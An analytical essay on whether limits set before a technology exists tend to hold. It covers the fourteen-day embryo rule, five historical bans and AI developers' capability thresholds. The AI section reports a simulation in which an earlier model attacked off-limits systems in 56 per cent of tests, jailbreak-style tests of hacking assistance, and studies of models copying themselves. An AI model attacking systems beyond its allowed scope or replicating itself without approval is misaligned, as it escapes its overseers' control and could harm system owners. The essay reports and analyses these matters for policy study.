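Hyun, Wilkerson and Johnston's argument depends partly on public attitudes, and evidence about British attitudes is limited. In January 2017 the polling company YouGov surveyed 1,740 people for the BBC about extending the limit to twenty-eight days. Forty-eight per cent supported the extension, 19 per cent wanted to keep the existing limit, 10 per cent wanted to ban embryo research and 23 per cent did not know.

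Supporters of extension were the largest group but fell just short of a majority. Excluding people who did not know, their share was about 62 per cent. The poll cannot show that attitudes had changed, because nobody seems to have put the same question to a similar sample in the 1980s. Letters to the Warnock committee were overwhelmingly hostile to embryo research, but they came from people who chose to write rather than from a sample of the public.

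In 2023 the Human Developmental Biology Initiative, a research programme with funding from the Wellcome Trust, held a public dialogue. BBC Science Focus' *Public supports 14-day embryo research limit extension* reports that the participants were "broadly reflective of the UK population" and spent fifteen hours on the subject. They met scientists, ethicists, policymakers and people with personal experience, such as of donating embryos. Most supported extending or otherwise modifying the rule, provided the new law was robust and respected the embryo.

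These participants knew far more than YouGov's respondents, so their views are better evidence of what the public might think after a proper debate, but weaker evidence of what it thinks now. "Some extension or modification" could mean two more days or a different kind of rule, and the Nuffield Council describes participants as open to reviewing the limit or extending it modestly. Participants also worried about slippery slopes and the misuse of technology. The organisers belonged to a field that would gain from a longer limit, which is a reason for some caution.

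The Nuffield Council's own dialogue may give a clearer answer. It began with community conversations in November 2025, according to the Council's *Science, ethics and the 14-day rule for human embryo research*, and later included the Citizens' Summit. The Council asked people to consider different ways of governing embryo research, so it may learn which safeguards they want as well as how many days they would accept. It does not appear to have published the results yet.

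A large majority in favour of a twenty-eight-day limit would do much to answer Cavaliere's argument from trust, but it would not answer her argument from respect, which is about how a majority should treat people who disagree with it.

### Would twenty-eight days be another early limit?

A twenty-eight-day limit would probably be adopted before it binds, since no one is known to have grown a human embryo even to day fifteen. The longest recorded culture is about fifteen days short of that limit. When the fourteen-day limit was proposed in 1984, the gap was about five days. Scientists may already be able to grow human embryos for longer than the record suggests, because the law has stopped them from finding out, and monkey embryos have developed well past day fourteen in the laboratory.

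Under the new limit, scientists would gain two weeks of development to study and give up nothing they could yet do. *The 14-Day Embryo Rule* says of the original limit that "it is easy to promise not to do something that you cannot do", and the same would be true of a promise not to grow embryos to day twenty-nine. Endorsing the new limit would reveal as little about anyone's intentions as endorsing the old one did in 1984.

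The new limit would also start at a disadvantage, because everyone would know that Parliament had already extended the limit once, soon after scientists first came close to it. A researcher who reached day twenty-seven could reasonably expect another extension, and so could a moderate deciding whether to trust the new limit. Parliament might reduce this problem by stating in advance what would justify a further change, and that better technique alone would not.

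In 2021, Hyun, Bredenoord and others suggested raising the limit more cautiously, by two or three days at a time after extensive public consultation. A limit of sixteen or seventeen days might bind almost at once, so the public would soon find out whether scientists and Parliament intended to keep it. But scientists would ask for a few more days after each success in the laboratory, and Parliament would have to repeat the argument every time.

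## Have other limits set ahead of a technology lasted?

Some limits set ahead of a technology have lasted, though none of the five cases compared here is a simple success. A 1995 ban on blinding lasers has the best record. Two bans from 1899, on bombing from balloons and on gas shells, had failed by the middle of the First World War, largely because each military power feared that its rivals would gain by ignoring them, and less because of poor wording. The international rules for mining the deep seabed survived only after governments rewrote them. A European ban on heritable genetic changes did not stop a scientist from making them in China, which had never joined the ban.

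| Limit | Adopted | When crossing became feasible | Demand for crossing | Legal form | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bombing from balloons | 1899, renewed 1907 | Crudely in 1849, usefully by about 1911 | Low in 1899, high by 1907 | Declaration that bound its parties only in wars with each other | It lapsed in 1905, and most great powers stayed out of the renewal |
| No gas projectiles | 1899 | 1914 to 1915 | Low in peacetime, very high in the war | Declaration with the same restriction | Germany released gas from cylinders in 1915, and both sides later fired gas shells |
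| No seabed mining without international permission | 1982 | Trials in 1978, no known commercial mining yet | Low for decades, now rising | Convention with its own licensing authority | Governments rewrote it in 1994, and the United States has challenged it since 2025 |
| No blinding lasers | 1995 | By 1995 | Moderate | Protocol to a weapons convention | No confirmed use in battle |
| No heritable genetic changes | 1997 | 2015 to 2018 | Low | European convention | A scientist in a country outside it crossed the line in 2018 |

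### Bombs from balloons

At a peace conference of twenty-six countries in The Hague in 1899, Russia proposed a ban on dropping explosives from balloons. The Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026) describes how Austria, besieging Venice in 1849, sent up paper balloons carrying explosives, some of which drifted back and blew up over the Austrian forces. The banned act had therefore been possible for fifty years, but nobody could yet do it usefully. Similarly, laboratories could keep an embryo in a dish for fourteen days before they could make it develop for that long.

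*The Two Hague Conferences*, a history from the period, records that a subcommission voted almost unanimously for a permanent ban on dropping explosives from balloons. A week later Captain Crozier of the United States, who had voted with the majority, asked for a ban of only five years. The balloons of 1899 could not be steered and carried little, so their explosives would fall "like useless hailstones" on soldiers and civilians alike. Crozier was happy to forbid their use, but he thought a better balloon might strike at the decisive point of a battle and shorten the war, and he did not want to rule that out without knowing whether it could. Russia asked for ten years without success, and the conference adopted the five-year ban unanimously.

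Crozier had in effect proposed the kind of easily corrected decision that David Collingridge would recommend eighty years later. But a limit with an end date needs new votes to continue, and it may need them just when the technology has begun to work. *The Two Hague Conferences* puts the ban's expiry in July 1904, five years after the signing. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives* gives September 1905, five years after the declaration took effect. The later date is more convincing because the database also shows that China ratified the declaration in November 1904, which would have been pointless if the ban had already ended.

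When a second conference met in 1907, delegates were hearing of a German airship that flew at thirty miles an hour. The French prime minister had spent two hours flying around Paris in another airship. Belgium proposed renewing the ban for five years, and Britain had the term changed to run until the end of a third peace conference. The vote was twenty-nine to eight, with seven abstentions. Germany, France and Russia voted against.

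According to the Lieber Institute, France was then the leading air power, Germany had a significant fleet of airships, and Russia was rapidly building its own. Britain and the United States had almost no military aircraft, so they gave up little by ratifying the renewal. lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907* lists them as the only great powers that did.

Japan abstained because, its delegates said, there was little use in being bound towards some powers while it had to keep perfecting air warfare against the others. The declaration's terms made this problem worse. It bound its parties only in wars with one another and stopped applying as soon as a country outside it joined the fighting, so it was almost certain to lapse in a large war. Italy, whose airmen bombed Ottoman forces in Libya in 1911, had not signed the renewal. Neither had Germany or France, so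 the ban was no obstacle to the bombing of the First World War.

The third conference never met, so the renewal has never expired. In 1942 the US War Department announced that the declaration "is not binding and will not be observed". The declaration has become relevant again because Ukraine has attacked Russian oil refineries with balloons that carry explosives and satellite positioning equipment. Neither Ukraine nor Russia is a party, but the United States and China are. Ted Richard, the American military lawyer who wrote the Lieber Institute's article, recommends that the United States formally withdraw, because the treaty has almost no practical use and leaving would let American forces adopt the new balloons. For most of a century the ban did not constrain those forces, so nobody needed to withdraw from it.

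### Gas shells and gas cylinders

At the same conference, Russia tried to ban all new and more powerful explosives. When other delegations resisted, its naval delegate, Captain Scheine, proposed a ban on shells that spread asphyxiating gas. Austria-Hungary's delegate objected that every explosive gives off some harmful gas. Scheine answered that he meant only shells made for that purpose, and the final text reflects his answer. In the ICRC's *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, the parties agree not to use "projectiles the sole object of which" is to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases.

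The narrow wording made sense in 1899 because it kept ordinary shells legal. But it did not cover gas released without a projectile, and a government could argue that a shell which also scattered metal had a second purpose and was therefore allowed.

Of the five limits, this one was among the furthest ahead of its technology. Captain Mahan, the American naval delegate, voted against it partly for that reason. No army had gas shells in practical use, so he thought delegates would be voting without knowing whether they were crueller than other weapons. He also found it illogical to worry about choking men with gas when a torpedo could sink a ship and drown four or five hundred. Andrew White, who led the American delegation, was not convinced. He noted in his diary that navies used torpedoes only against military forces, whereas gas could kill civilians in a besieged town. Every country at the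 conference signed except the United States and Britain, and Britain joined eight years later (FCDO, 1907).

The first gas weapons of the First World War were shells. 1914-1918-online's *Gas Warfare* recounts that German forces used them without effect at Neuve Chapelle in October 1914 and against the Russians at Bolimów the following January. They then looked for another method, and on 22 April 1915, near Ypres, they opened storage cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas to the opposing trenches. The attack devastated the unprepared defenders.

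When an MP asked the following month whether any convention forbade releasing gas from cylinders, Harold Tennant, a War Office minister, conceded that the declaration's terms covered only projectiles. He added that "obviously the diffusion of the gases was the object of the prohibition", according to Hansard for 18 May 1915. The declaration failed because of a gap in its coverage. Its text had not changed, but soldiers were dying in the way it was meant to prevent.

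There is little evidence that Germany chose cylinders to exploit the gap in the declaration. The failure of the shells was reason enough to try something else. The official *German Statement on the Use of Poison Gas* (1915), released to the press that June, defended Germany by accusing France of using gas first and so breaking the rule, not by arguing from the declaration's wording. It reproduced a French instruction from February on grenades and cartridges that irritated the eyes, nose and throat. The statement was wartime propaganda, and the French instruction describes the vapours as not deadly in small quantities. Other German officials may have relied on the declaration's wording elsewhere.

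Releasing gas from cylinders was not clearly lawful either, because the Hague rules on land warfare also prohibited poison. Better wording probably would not have saved the gas declaration, since both sides fired shells filled with lethal gas during 1916, which the declaration did forbid. Under its own terms, the declaration stopped binding anyone in the war when the United States, which had never joined it, entered in April 1917.

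### Blinding lasers

*New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) recounts that Sweden and Switzerland first raised the subject at a Red Cross conference in 1986, when most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. They looked at how lasers damage the eye, and at the common argument that blinding a soldier is better than killing him. Louise Doswald-Beck was deputy head of the legal division at the ICRC, which had campaigned for the 1995 ban.

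Blinding laser weapons already existed when they were banned in 1995. That spring Norinco, a Chinese company, was advertising a portable laser whose uses included injuring the eyes of enemy soldiers. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people permanently from up to a kilometre away. Britain had even fitted such lasers to warships in the early 1980s, though it later gave them up. The ban was early only in that nobody had yet used these weapons in battle. Doswald-Beck calls it the first ban on a weapon before its use in battle since the 1868 ban on small exploding bullets, but gas shells were also banned before they were used, in 1899.

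The weapons were nearly on sale, which helped the campaign because governments could no longer treat them as a distant possibility. In January 1995 the United States was the only delegation to oppose a ban outright. Human Rights Watch published a report on the American programmes in May, and fifty-one members of Congress wrote to the Secretary of Defense in July. On 1 September the Secretary, William Perry, announced that his department would prohibit lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. The army was ordered to cancel the rifle-mounted laser on 5 October, the same day negotiators in Vienna settled the text of the protocol.

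In his announcement, Perry also explained why the United States could agree to the protocol. He called lasers "absolutely vital" to American forces, which used them to measure distances, guide weapons and communicate. The protocol does not restrict these uses or cover people who are blinded incidentally, so armies gave up one use of lasers without losing those they valued most.

The negotiators had a dispute over wording much like the one about gas shells. The United States proposed to ban lasers "specifically designed" to blind. The French delegation understood "specifically" to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted any weapon with a second purpose. At the ICRC's urging, the negotiators clarified that the protocol applies to lasers designed to blind "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions".

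The protocol has other gaps. It prohibits using these lasers and transferring them, but not making them, because several delegations thought a ban on production would require intrusive inspections. It also exempts incidental blinding by lasers used against optical equipment. Doswald-Beck pointed out that a laser aimed at binoculars blinds the person holding them without damaging the binoculars, and argued that nobody could honestly call this incidental.

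In 1996 she found that governments were following the protocol's general purpose and not exploiting its gaps. The American programme had ended, and Norinco seemed to have withdrawn its weapon. The protocol took effect in July 1998, and the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* lists 109 parties. There seems to be no confirmed case since then of an army using a banned laser in battle. The ban may have been fairly easy to obey, however, because it still allowed soldiers to shoot their enemies.

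### Limits that outsiders never accepted

The seabed regime is a different sort of limit because it permits mining under conditions. Part XI of the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea declares the minerals of the international seabed to be the common heritage of mankind, and nobody may mine them without permission from an international authority. The limit came after engineers had shown that the mining method could work, though not that it could make money. In 1978 an industrial consortium raised several hundred tonnes of metal-rich nodules from the floor of the Pacific.

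The 1982 terms capped production, obliged mining companies to share technology, and set up an international mining enterprise to compete with them. The United States, Britain and West Germany refused to sign. Because most of the likely miners had rejected the regime, it could not control much mining. In 1994 governments adopted an agreement that removed the production caps and the compulsory sharing of technology. Britain and Germany then joined, but the United States still did not ratify. The 1994 agreement kept the principle that nobody may mine without permission, but dropped most of the conditions to which industrial countries had objected.

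For thirty years there was little reason to mine the international seabed, because mines on land supplied the same metals more cheaply. In April 2025 President Trump ordered his officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under a 1980 American law, and a company applied to mine in the Pacific without the international authority's permission. No commercial mining is known to have begun there. The limit has therefore not yet failed, but the United States now has an interest in crossing it and no treaty obligation to respect it.

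The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997 was much further ahead of the technology. Its Article 13 allows changes to the human genome only for prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and forbids any that aim to alter the genome of a person's descendants. Researchers first reported editing the genes of human embryos eighteen years later, in 2015. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV.

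China is not a party to the convention, so He Jiankui did not violate it, but he broke Chinese rules and a court sentenced him to three years in prison. China later made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime. The convention appears unchanged in 2026. About thirty countries have ratified it. Britain, Germany and the United States have not, though some of these have bans of their own. In 2025 an American start-up announced plans to study embryo editing as a way of preventing inherited disease. No scientist in a country bound by the convention is publicly known to have breached it, which suggests that it has held where it applies. National laws and low demand for births from edited embryos could equally explain the absence of known breaches.

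### What separates the limits that held

Low demand explains much of why some limits have lasted, because substitutes supplied most of what people would have gained by crossing them. Couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can usually have embryos tested and choose an unaffected one, so very few of them need gene editing. Buyers of nickel and cobalt have been able to get them from mines on land instead of the seabed. Armies that gave up blinding lasers kept their other lasers and their guns. By contrast, a country without bombers had no obvious substitute once its neighbours had them.

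This explanation is too easy to apply in hindsight. If a limit holds, one can always say that nobody really wanted to cross it. The laser case is less open to this objection because there is evidence of demand from before the ban. Two manufacturers were ready to sell, and the US Army was ready to buy. That demand was apparently weak enough for a few months of public and political pressure to overcome it.

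Demand can also be low because of the limit. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) describes this happening with technologies that people restricted for other reasons. Nuclear power stations became cheaper as companies built more of them, until regulation and public opposition slowed construction from about 1970. Companies then had fewer chances to learn, and nuclear power has struggled to compete on price. Opponents of geoengineering, which would cool the planet artificially, object that nobody has shown it to be safe, but opposition has also prevented the small experiments that might show this. An early limit may work in the same way, because few engineers will spend their careers improving a weapon that their government has promised not to use.

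Wording seems to matter less than the chlorine cylinder case suggests. The balloon declaration had the broad language that the gas declaration lacked. Its text, in the ICRC's *Declaration (IV,1), to Prohibit, for the Term of Five Years, the Launching*, covered balloons and "other new methods of a similar nature", which could easily include aeroplanes. It failed anyway, because the main air powers refused to renew it. In its 1940 manual, which the Lieber Institute quotes, the US Army even denied that the renewed ban restricted modern military aircraft attacking armed forces or defended places. The laser protocol has held despite obvious gaps. Good wording helps governments that want to obey a limit understand what it requires, but it can't do much to restrain a government that wants to be free of it.

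Competition between rivals explains more of the pattern. In 1899 several delegations would vote for a ban only if every other country did, since a power that gave up a weapon alone would be worse off. The two declarations reflected this fear, as they stopped binding their parties once a country outside the agreement joined a war. Each government therefore had to prepare for the ban to lapse, which gave the others a reason to prepare too. Germany used the same reasoning to defend its use of gas. The fourteen-day rule has faced no comparable pressure, because a country that stops an experiment does not risk losing a war.

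A limit can survive rivalry. In 1995 the United States and China were the two countries with blinding lasers ready for sale, and both supported the protocol. The weapons were small and would probably have spread widely, so a country that introduced them could soon have seen its own soldiers blinded. At a news briefing on the cancellation of the American laser, the Department of Defense said one reason was the hope of preventing this spread. A limit seems more likely to last when the most capable rivals accept it and each would lose more if everyone crossed it than it could gain by crossing first.

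The timing of the five limits also fits what Crozier and Mahan argued in 1899. The bans on gas shells and heritable genetic changes were furthest ahead of the technology, and somebody has since done what each was meant to prevent. The laser protocol came latest in its technology's development and has the best record. Its negotiators could examine actual weapons, decide which uses of lasers to protect, and write a definition to match. This is only weak evidence against acting very early, because lasers also differed from gas in how much armies wanted them, and a protocol negotiated five years later might have faced armies that already owned blinding lasers and had trained soldiers to use them.

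### Why five cases give no success rate

These five limits are discussed largely because they are well known, and a different five could easily have a better or worse record. Two of them came from the same conference and broke down in the same war, so they are hardly independent tests. All five are international agreements, while the fourteen-day rule is mostly national law.

The five also include only limits that governments adopted. In 1899 Russia proposed restrictions on the size of naval guns, on warships fitted with rams and on submarine torpedo boats, and the conference adopted none. Several delegates defended the submarine as a weapon small countries needed, and a commission split ten to nine. Governments refused to give up weapons they had or expected to need, but accepted limits on balloons that could not be steered and gas shells that did not exist. As Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would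 predict, the limits available for study are mostly those that seemed to require little of governments at the time.

The success rate of early limits can depend heavily on how they are counted. Suppose that governments have adopted 100 such limits. For sixty of them, the technology never arrives. Of the other forty, twenty hold and twenty fail. Counting every unbroken limit gives a success rate of 80 per cent, while counting only the limits that faced a working technology gives 50 per cent. A historian who finds all the failures, because they were dramatic, but only half of the twenty real successes will report 33 per cent. A researcher who looks only for examples of restraint will report 100 per cent.

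Existing collections mostly take this last approach. AI Impacts, a research group, looks for cases in which someone could have gained a great deal from a technology but held back out of concern for others. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* describes how researchers find possible cases by brainstorming, asking other people and reading, and then choose a promising one to study. This method can show how restraint works but not how often it succeeds, because the researchers looked only for successes.

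AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that the group has investigated: geoengineering, nuclear power and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It also gives a longer list of plausible but uninvestigated cases, including the genetic engineering of humans. That case is hard to classify, because almost nobody has edited a child's genes, which can count as restraint, but one scientist has, which can count as a failure. Korzekwa also doubts that anyone was strongly tempted in the three investigated cases, because the possible benefits, though enormous, would have gone mostly to the public and not to the companies or officials who had to decide.

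The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has made a much larger collection. His *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) lists examples ranging from abandoned nuclear weapons programmes to a Soviet forerunner of the internet. He later put the number of candidate cases at about 160, many of which still needed much more analysis. Few of the published examples began with a formal limit set in advance. Some technologies cost too much or lost out in bureaucratic disputes. In England, nobody built mechanised sawmills for centuries because people wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

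Maas argues that people tend to be too pessimistic about restraining technology because they remember terrible weapons and broken treaties, and forget technologies that nobody built. When they do remember one, they tend to assume that it would never have worked. He is probably right about what people remember, but some technologies may have gone unbuilt without any restraint. *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint*, a version of the same essay, notes that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons even after an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. If that treaty had passed, it would now look like a success. *Efficacy of AI Activism* also looks for cases in which people refused a technology, to challenge the view that technology is inevitable.

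Researchers could get a fairer estimate by listing every limit that governments or professional bodies set on a technology before it worked, regardless of what happened next, and then tracking whether each one lasted. Limits on technologies that never arrived would be the hardest to find, because nobody has had a reason to write about them since.

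## What happened to AI limits set before the capability existed?

AI developers have rewritten all four limits traced here, in most cases before a model had clearly reached them. In 2023 OpenAI promised not to develop a model further while its risk remained "critical". In September 2026 it announced that a model had reached the Critical level for hacking, and released it two days later with extra safeguards. Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. Both companies downgraded their limits on self-replication, and Anthropic has repeatedly redefined its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Developers halted work several times in 2026, mostly because something had already gone wrong.

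### Promises that begin with "if"

Some AI red lines restrict only how AI is used. For example, governments could obey a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons however capable AI became. Under a capability threshold, the developer tests each new model and must add safeguards or stop if one reaches the stated level of ability, regardless of how it is used.

A promise to respond in this way is an if-then commitment. Karnofsky (2024), who helped develop the idea, writes that the developer also commits to delaying deployment if necessary. The capability might be helping a science graduate make a biological weapon. The safeguards might be filters that block such help and security good enough to stop criminals from stealing the model.

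According to *Scaling AI Safely*, from the Federation of American Scientists, Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023. A few days later METR, which tests AI models and had helped write Anthropic's policy, published a general outline for such policies. OpenAI published its policy in December.

People who disagreed about the danger could support the same commitment. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) points out that they only have to agree that certain situations would call for certain measures, not that major risks are imminent. A sceptic who thinks the capability will never arrive expects never to have to carry out the measures, while someone who expects it next year gets a promise they think will soon apply. In the earlier invented example, people who saw a 20 per cent chance that the technology would arrive gave up something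 worth 93, but a sceptic who put the chance at 1 per cent would give up less than 5.

The commitments also suited people who wanted policy to follow evidence. Transformer, a publication on AI, noted that the commitments closely resembled a proposal for "evidence-based" AI policy, which planned responses in advance to possible discoveries about AI.

But this agreement depends on the sceptics' forecast that the capability won't arrive. If it does, they face a burden they never expected and have a strong reason to argue that the model hasn't reached the threshold.

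### Statements by scientists, companies and governments

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety. They proposed red lines against AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks, or deceive their makers.

Two months later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to state the level at which a risk from their models would become intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. They promised to publish their frameworks in time for a summit in France in 2025. By September 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment, only Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed ones.

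In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government had publicly proposed to give up that control, so the statement required little of either.

The most ambitious text was the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent people signed in September 2025. They asked governments to agree on clear and verifiable red lines by the end of 2026. No such agreement was known as of early October 2026.

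These statements contain little about how to establish that a system has crossed a line. The companies' own policies are much more detailed, and the companies have published successive versions, so readers can trace a limit from its first wording to its first test.

### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set out a plan to rate each model's risk, both with and without safeguards, as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating with safeguards was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or below. Development of a model rated critical without safeguards could therefore continue if safeguards lowered the rating to high or below.

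OpenAI's head of preparedness, Aleksander Madry, said in Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) that "we really need to have science", but OpenAI described its risk levels as speculative and expected to refine them. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the AI commentator thezvi was very glad that the framework existed but thought its Critical thresholds were too high. He also warned that it would work only if OpenAI honoured its spirit.

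OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) changed the test for Critical and the consequences of meeting it. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First test for Critical in cybersecurity | The model develops working zero-day exploits, unaided, "across all software projects" | It does so in "many hardened real-world critical systems" |
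| Second test, sufficient on its own | The model devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal | Unchanged |
| Further development | Only if the risk is high or below with safeguards | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |
| Release | Only if the risk is medium or below with safeguards | Only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |

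The new first test made the limit stricter in one respect, because it was easier to meet. The old test required showing that a model could break into all software, which nobody could realistically do. OpenAI also replaced a rating with a broader judgement about whether its safeguards were good enough. A group of OpenAI's own leaders makes the recommendation, management accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision.

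Sixteen months later, on 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in a forthcoming model called Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the finding on 1 September and gave the evidence. During a test on twenty recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, Astra found and used two zero-days. In another test, it built a chain of exploits that could run commands on a computer once the computer's browser opened a single file.

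Under the 2023 wording, OpenAI might not have had to call this Critical. Success against one hardened browser and one hardened operating system falls far short of success against all software, although Astra could still have met the second test.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after confirming the finding and twenty-seven days after the first public warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

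In between, OpenAI did delay parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. It gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities. It also accepted that its new monitoring would sometimes stop legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that this would include work unrelated to cybersecurity.

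The company's own tests suggest that the protections had improved. When testers tried to trick the models into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters outside the model would have to catch the requests Astra did not refuse. In a simulation designed to induce models to attack off-limits systems instead of solving a hard task, Sol attempted such attacks in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none.

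It is harder to say whether OpenAI kept its promise. The 2025 text called for OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards for the Critical level, but the company described only delays to parts of the work. OpenAI could answer that the duty to halt began only when it confirmed that Astra had reached that level, and that by then it had specified what the safeguards must do. On that reading, the rule never required a halt. Because OpenAI decided both when Astra was Critical and when the safeguards were sufficient, it also decided how long the limit would restrict the model.

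### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. Announcing the policy in September 2023, Anthropic wrote that it would have to pause training temporarily if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* calls this commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

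Anthropic left the higher levels largely blank in the first version of its policy, explaining that definitions written so early "would almost certainly not stand the test of time". It promised to write the ASL-4 measures before it reached ASL-3.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) sets out what Anthropic would do if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that the company could not yet provide. It would first try temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If those failed, it would withdraw the model from customers or delete its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It would also pause the training of any equally or more capable model until ASL-3 security was ready. Anthropic expected it would rarely have to go beyond temporary measures.

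Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, apparently without having to pause. It had eased two relevant requirements shortly before. In March it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below, because it now thought this would add needless complexity. In May it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against model theft by employees with extensive access, because it judged that the threats at that level did not warrant such protection. Both reasons may be sound, but Anthropic itself benefited from the easier requirements.

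In a smaller example, Anthropic completed a set of tests in 2024 three days after its three-month deadline, according to its public record of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026). It then extended the interval to six months, saying that the shorter one led to rushed and poorer tests.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general pledge. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

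1. The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either, and by the time a longer laboratory study ended, more powerful models were available.
2. Governments had acted slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
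3. One company might be unable to provide the higher safeguards. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which had judged its highest security standard "currently not possible".

These rested on the argument that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. The world could then be less safe than if nobody had paused.

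Anthropic had anticipated the competition it faced in 2026. It wrote that it had recognised from the beginning that it might not manage the later safeguards alone, and had hoped that governments would by then see the danger and help. A footnote in version 2.2 allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection. In that case it would publicly acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

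The new policy in effect makes that exception the general rule. In the table's scenario, Anthropic has a highly capable model and can't yet show it is safe.

| Situation | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No rival is close | Pause | Delay while Anthropic has a significant lead |
| Every close rival can show that it has contained the risk | Pause | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
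| A close rival lacks equivalent safeguards | Pause, unless Anthropic lowers its own requirements | No commitment to delay |

Anthropic expects it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies. It has replaced the rest of the pledge with published safety goals, which it doesn't treat as binding, and reports on its models' risks every three to six months.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. He also asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic cannot. Firstpost reported that Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

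The policy had always allowed Anthropic's board to change it, so the company did not break a rule by rewriting it. The only constraint was the damage a change would do to the company's reputation. Critics complain that people trusted the pledge more than its terms justified.

Anthropic ended the pledge before the pledge had ever stopped it from training a model, at about the point when the company could see what keeping it might involve. Anthropic admitted that the situation it feared, in which it paused and careless rivals did not, "has not yet arisen", but it chose to restructure the policy before it reached the higher levels. It could have kept the pledge in name by defining ASL-4 so that compliance was easy, but it considered this and rejected it as contrary to the policy's spirit.

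Part of the policy has survived in law. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes frameworks like it as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic says these laws and codes have begun to require developers to write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Companies can accept this duty to plan and disclose much more easily than a duty to stop.

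### Self-replication

Self-replication was among the Beijing red lines, and Anthropic and OpenAI had each set a limit on it in 2023. Anthropic would raise its safeguards if a model could copy itself and adapt without help. OpenAI would rate a model's autonomy as Critical if, among other things, the model could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild".

In December 2024 Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai released a paper called *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They reported that two freely available models had made working copies of themselves, Meta's in 50 per cent of trials and Alibaba's in 90 per cent.

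The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, was more cautious in *RepliBench* (2025). It found that the best models could do many of the separate tasks that self-replication requires and were improving quickly, but did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating themselves. They struggled, for example, to pass the identity checks that some companies require before renting out computers, and to keep their copies running reliably.

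The two findings are compatible. A model that can copy itself onto a computer its testers have provided may still be unable to obtain a computer, pay for it and avoid removal. Because "self-replication" can mean the copying alone or all of these steps, two laboratories could disagree in good faith about whether a model had crossed the red line. Both findings also predate the models of 2026, so they are weak evidence of what current systems can do.

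The companies had already begun to downgrade this limit. In October 2024, two months before the Fudan announcement, Anthropic turned its threshold into a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing and faster preparation but not automatically require stronger safeguards. Anthropic explained that it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, but now believed that replication at the level it had first considered did not justify ASL-3 protection.

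OpenAI moved self-replication to a list of research topics in April 2025 because it did not think its account of the danger was mature enough. If a model has this ability, OpenAI plans to move self-replication back to the list of risks it formally tracks. No threshold in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy mentions replication by name.

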